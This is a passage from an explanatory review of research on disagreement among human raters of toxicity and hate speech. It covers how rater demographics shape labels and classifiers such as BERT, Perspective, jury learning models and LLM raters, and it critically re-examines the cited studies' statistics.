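Their results for other datasets suggest that averages can hide differences between raters as well as between texts. In a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters, neither ideology nor age had a clear main effect, but the effect of age depended on ideology. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In an international dataset, the researchers randomly split the raters into two halves and analyzed each separately.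 The only rater characteristic with a clear main effect in both halves was how much the rater valued protecting vulnerable people from harm. Only about half of all clear effects appeared in both halves, so even a large sample does not guarantee that a result will recur.

### How many ratings are needed to find group differences

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Polarization to Annotator Groups*, look for texts on which ratings form separate clusters and ask whether group membership explains the split. They measure the split on each text before averaging so that opposite disagreements don't cancel out.

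A text scores 0 if its ratings form a single cluster and close to 1 if they form clearly separate ones. The researchers calculate this score within a group and compare it with the score for random sets of raters of the same size:

group measure = (split within the group − split in random sets) / (1 − split in random sets)

If the average split is 0.1 within a group and 0.4 in random sets, the measure is (0.1 − 0.4) / 0.6, or −0.5. A negative value therefore means members of the group agree with each other more than random raters do. The paper interprets the sign the opposite way, but an example in *Usage Examples*, the documentation for the researchers' software, apunim, supports the formula. In it, two groups that agree internally but oppose each other receive values of −1.35 and −1.78.

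Some of the paper's conclusions reverse when the sign is read according to the formula. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, very religious raters (0.049) were slightly more divided among themselves, although Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos describe them as agreeing with each other. The value for raters to whom religion is not important is −0.080. Conservatives (0.033) were slightly more divided than random sets of raters, and liberals (−0.029) were slightly less divided. All of these values are small.

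The values are larger in the second study by Sap and colleagues. They are −0.297 for Black raters, who agreed with each other more than random sets of raters did, and 0.140 for white raters, who agreed less. The positive value may reflect politics more than race, because each post went to two white conservatives and two white liberals, which made disagreement among white raters likely.

Five ratings per comment are too few to trace much disagreement to groups. At best, three raters come from one group and two from another, and it is hard to tell from two or three ratings whether a group is divided. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew sets of raters of different sizes to see how much the results varied, and found that adding raters beyond about 20 per text made little difference. Twenty may still be too few for a small group. If 16% of raters are LGBTQ+, as in the survey by Kumar and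 colleagues, a random set of 20 contains about three LGBTQ+ raters.

### Disagreement over reclaimed slurs

Recruiting more raters from the targeted community will not necessarily produce a clear answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed to express solidarity or pride. They recruited 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. Six rated posts with the n-word, six the f-word (a slur against gay men) and nine the b-word. Each group judged 100 posts.

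The raters decided whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the community and then assuming that the author did not. The table shows their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Slur | Author belongs to the community | Author does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.17 | 0.24 |
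| B-word | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The raters agreed somewhat more on whether a slur was derogatory, but alpha was still only 0.33. The alpha of −0.06 for the n-word does not necessarily mean that raters disagreed widely, because alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Most raters may have wanted to report outsiders who use the word, which would leave little variation in their answers.

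Missing context explains some of the disagreement. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One rater took this as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. In some f-word posts, the word was British slang for cigarettes. Chance and colleagues gave the raters no training. Their sample was small and came mainly from networks of people who work in AI, so the study can't establish how much each community as a whole disagrees.

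The researchers also interviewed seven of the raters, who described differences that more context would not remove. One trans participant had not reclaimed the f-word because they saw it as reclaimed mainly by cisgender gay men. For this participant, belonging to the LGBTQIA+ community was not enough to make someone an insider to the word.

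## What the differences do to classifiers

A classifier learns from raters' labels, so it may also learn the differences between groups of raters. All three US studies tested this, using either BERT (a language model from 2018) or versions of Perspective from the early 2020s. Their results do not describe current systems.

### One classifier per rater pool

Goyal and colleagues trained three BERT models on the same news comments, each with labels from a different rater pool. They compared the models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

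| Model | HateCheck | Civil Comments | Synthetic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.746 | 0.903 | 0.973 |
| LGBTQ | 0.792 | 0.869 | 0.987 |
| African American | 0.709 | 0.914 | 0.972 |
| Perspective | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.994 |

The LGBTQ model did best on HateCheck, a set of short statements written to test hate speech detectors. It ranked about 46 more of every 1,000 pairs correctly than the control model, but it came last on Civil Comments. The African American model did worse than the control model on HateCheck and slightly better on Civil Comments.

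Goyal and colleagues point out that none of the test sets' raters came from specialized pools. The LGBTQ model may have scored low on Civil Comments because it learned poorly, or because it learned LGBTQ raters' judgments well and the people who labelled the test set disagreed with them. Testing each model against new labels from all three pools would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

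HateCheck also tests for hate speech rather than toxicity. An insult aimed at an individual is labeled non-hateful in HateCheck but would be toxic under Jigsaw's definition. This mismatch probably lowers the AUC of all four models, though perhaps not equally.

The paper gives only one result per model. Retraining a model with different random starting values usually changes its results a little, and the pools' labels differed little on average. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know how much of a gap of 0.03 or 0.05 comes from the raters.

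The researchers also tested how the models score harmless comments that mention an identity group. For each identity term, they combined harmless comments containing the term with toxic comments that lacked it, and calculated the AUC. A low AUC means that the term itself raises toxicity scores too much. The control model did relatively poorly for "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The LGBTQ model did better on all four, though only slightly for "gay". The African American model did better than the control on "muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer", so labels from one minority group do not necessarily improve how a model scores comments about another.

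The LGBTQ model did better than the control model on some comments and worse on others. It gave a toxicity score of 0.115 to a comment that began "As you know, I support the LGBT cause", while the control model gave it 0.520. But it gave 0.733 to a comment that objected to calling homosexuality a failure to love God, while the control model gave it 0.385.

### Whose ratings Perspective resembled

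Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in their study of 571 posts. They split the raters at the mean of each attitude scale and calculated a correlation for each group. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (r = 0.29) than with those of low scorers (r = 0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual cutoff for significance (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the analysis a pilot study.

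Perspective's scores account for only about 8% and 3% of the variation in the ratings (the squared correlations), so they matched neither half well. The raters were also judging racism, while Perspective estimates toxicity.

Sap and colleagues conclude that Perspective seems to underestimate the toxicity of anti-Black posts in the same way as raters with high racist-beliefs scores. The correlations can't show this, because subtracting the same amount from every Perspective score would make the system more lenient but leave every correlation unchanged. A simpler explanation for the gap between the correlations may be that raters with low racist-beliefs scores rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist. Their ratings would then vary little, which tends to weaken a correlation.

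Some results were stronger for posts in African American English. Perspective's scores correlated more with women's racism ratings than with men's (a difference of 0.22, p < 0.001), and more with language purists' racism ratings than with other raters' (0.14, p = 0.003). The difference between white and Black raters was 0.08 and not significant (p = 0.07).

Kumar and colleagues examined Perspective's largest errors by comparing its scores with the average of five ratings. Among 100 comments that Perspective scored far too high, 82% contained profanity that raters did not find toxic, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!" Among 100 that it scored far too low, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. These errors are more direct evidence that Perspective overrated swearwords and missed some prejudice, but the study does not link them to a particular group of raters.

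### Separate thresholds for people and groups

Kumar and colleagues also tested how well Perspective could predict which comments people wanted to see. With a single threshold for everyone, its accuracy was 0.37. With thresholds tuned to each person, its average accuracy was 0.68, which the paper reports as an improvement of 86%. Tuning thresholds to demographic groups helped much less. The largest gain was 20.6%, for age, and there was no gain for LGBTQ+ status or politics.

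Most of the 86% gain comes from a weak baseline. The single threshold's accuracy of 0.37 is worse than a coin toss, and its precision of 0.35 means that people objected to only 35% of the comments it flagged. With accuracy this close to precision, the threshold must have flagged nearly everything, unless Perspective did worse than chance. People therefore wanted to see roughly 65% of the comments, so a filter that flagged nothing would have been right about 65% of the time. Kumar and colleagues don't report this figure, which is an estimate from the published accuracy and precision. Personal thresholds are only about three percentage points more accurate than such a filter.

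The baseline is so low because the researchers chose thresholds by one measure and compared them by another. They maximized the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of unwanted comments that the filter catches. If 35% of comments are unwanted, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.35 and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2 × 0.35 × 1 / (0.35 + 1) = 0.52.

A classifier that flags nothing catches no unwanted comments and gets an F1 score of 0. Accuracy, unlike F1, also counts acceptable comments that are correctly left alone, so a threshold that flags nearly everything has very low accuracy.

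The group results have the same problem. If each group's threshold also flags nearly every comment, the threshold's accuracy is close to the share of comments that the group does not want to see, no matter how well Perspective ranks them. The lack of a gain from setting thresholds by LGBTQ+ status is therefore only weak evidence against group thresholds.

The result for personal thresholds is probably too optimistic. Most people rated only 20 comments, and the researchers' description of their method includes no separate test comments. A threshold chosen to fit 20 answers will usually fit them better than it fits the next 20. People who objected to nothing received the maximum threshold, so the filter was always right for them. For another 21.6%, the best threshold was 0, which flags everything. Choosing only between filtering everything and filtering nothing for each person might have worked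 nearly as well.

### How a model can keep raters apart

A model must learn from individual ratings to capture disagreement about which of two comments is worse. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys more than 110 works on disagreement between raters and describes two designs for such models.

One classifier design predicts each rater's label separately. A shared language model turns the comment into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a small layer for each rater turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. Training on one person's rating adjusts the shared model and that person's layer but not the other layers, so two raters' layers can predict opposite labels for the same comment. However, each layer learns from only one person's ratings, and a new rater has no trained layer.

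The other design represents each rater by a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. A single network combines the embedding with the representation of the comment, so ratings from one person can improve predictions for similar people. This makes it practical to model thousands of raters who each labelled only a few comments.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used embeddings to let people choose whose judgments a classifier follows. They trained their model on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected. Besides an embedding for each rater, it has embeddings for the groups to which the rater belongs. These draw on ratings from all members of a group, while the individual embedding captures how one person differs from the others. The system then works in four steps:

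1. A user decides who should fill the seats on a jury, for example six women and six men, or extra LGBTQ+ members for posts about LGBTQ+ rights.
2. The system randomly selects raters from the dataset who fit those seats.
3. It predicts each selected rater's score for the comment and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats the selection many times and reports the median of the jury averages, along with how much the juries differed.

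Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of nonbinary people as the dataset's pool of raters. These juries changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jurors matters, but the changes were not necessarily improvements. The dataset also has few nonbinary raters, so a handful of people can influence many decisions.

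The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. This shows the benefit of modeling individuals, but not that demographic information helped, because the standard model had no information about the raters.

### Does demographic information improve predictions?

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of demographics in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 people from the same survey data and built a model with one output per rater. They then added a layer for each demographic group between the shared language model and the individual outputs, so that all women's predictions, for example, passed through one layer. They tested gender, age, education and sexual orientation one at a time.

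As a control, they randomly shuffled people among the groups, because extra layers can improve a model even if the groups mean nothing. The model with real groups did not perform significantly better than the one with shuffled groups or the one without group layers. For women's ratings, the average F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 100) was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

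This experiment tests whether demographics improve a model's predictions for a person once it has trained on that person's ratings, about 22 on average. Demographics might still help with people whose ratings the model has not trained on.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested both situations with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. They trained it on five datasets, including the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and the chatbot safety ratings in DICES. Along with the text, the model received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), a number identifying the rater, or both.

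Demographic details improved the model's predictions of how raters in its training data would judge new texts, but each rater's identification number improved them much more. Adding demographic details to the number brought no substantial further gain. For raters outside the training data, demographic details barely helped.

The researchers explained the difference by comparing raters with rare and common combinations of traits. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. The largest gains came from raters with unique combinations, and those with common ones showed no consistent gain, so the model had mainly learned to recognize individuals.

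Two papers from 2026 report larger benefits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) combines traits such as education, politics, age, race and religion to predict individual labels in the data from Kumar and colleagues. Its model had an F1 score of 0.645, compared with 0.543 for a model with one output per rater and 0.486 for a text-only model. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that the 2023 experiment found no benefit because separate outputs need more ratings per person. This explanation is plausible, and it weakens that experiment as evidence that demographics are useless.

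However, the advantage over the text-only model depends heavily on how the software represents the text. It was 0.159 with the representation used in the main results, but only 0.036 with BERT and 0.032 with RoBERTa. The text-only model also learned from majority labels but was tested on individual ones, so some of the remaining advantage may come from this mismatch rather than from demographics. The paper's counts imply that about two thirds of the raters in the test data also appeared in the training data. Rare combinations of traits could therefore identify individual raters here too, and the researchers did not test the model with shuffled traits.

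Zhang and Çöltekin also measure how often raters with similar representations in the model share a trait. The rate is 2.86 times chance for education and 1.22 times chance for sexuality. These ratios don't show that education matters more, because their maximums differ. Two random raters have the same recorded sexuality 76% of the time, so the ratio for sexuality can't exceed 1.31, while the ratio for education could reach about 4. The traits are also the model's input, so raters who share them may have similar representations even if the traits have little to do with their ratings.

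Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model groups without identifying individuals. Their model predicts how raters from one racial group would label a post that targets a particular group. A platform can then choose how much weight each group of raters gets:

final probability = sum over rater groups of (weight × predicted probability for that group).

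The weights add up to 1 and can depend on whom the post targets. In the tests, all the weight went to raters from the targeted group, so for a post about Black people, only the prediction for Black raters counted.

On a dataset that appears to be the one from Kumar and colleagues, one version of the new model scored an F1 of 0.68. A model that received the rater's group as extra words in the text scored 0.60, and one that used only the targeted group scored 0.56. On a separate hate speech dataset, the new model reduced the gap in recall between racial groups, but it detected 70% of hateful posts for Black people and only 53% for Asian people. The competing models differ in design as well as in demographic information, and the main results include no comparison with a text-only model or with shuffled groups.

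| Study | What the model predicts | Main comparison | Evidence that demographics help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Individual ratings | Model trained on combined labels | Not tested separately in this comparison |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023 | Labels from known raters | No groups, and shuffled groups | No significant gain |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025 | Ratings from known and new raters | Text alone, and identification numbers | Some gain for known raters, almost none for new ones |
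| Zhang and Çöltekin | Individual labels, mostly from known raters | Text alone with majority labels, and one output per rater | Gain of 0.03 to 0.16 in F1 over text alone |
| Gupta and colleagues | Labels from racial groups of raters | Two other models that use group information | Gain of 0.08 to 0.12 in F1, but the designs also differ |

The better-controlled experiments suggest that knowing a few of a person's demographic traits does little to help a model predict how that person will rate a text. They did not test whether a model can predict how a group typically judges posts that target it. A platform that wants to follow a community's view needs that second kind of prediction, and the model by Gupta and colleagues comes closer to providing it.

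### Language models as raters

Researchers now also ask language models to rate text directly. They can prompt a model to answer as a person with certain traits would, but Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that this had inconsistent effects without further training. Their study did not compare how closely the models matched different groups.

In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments with LLMs* (2025), Huaman Sun and colleagues tested nine language models on POPQUORN. They found that most agreed more closely with White raters than with Black or Asian raters about offensiveness and politeness. Adding demographic traits to the prompt did not reliably help.

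This is some evidence that language models match certain groups better, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The re-analysis by Maurer and colleagues did not confirm the racial differences in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings. White raters were also the largest group, which can make their average rating less noisy and so easier for any model to match. Newer models may give different results.
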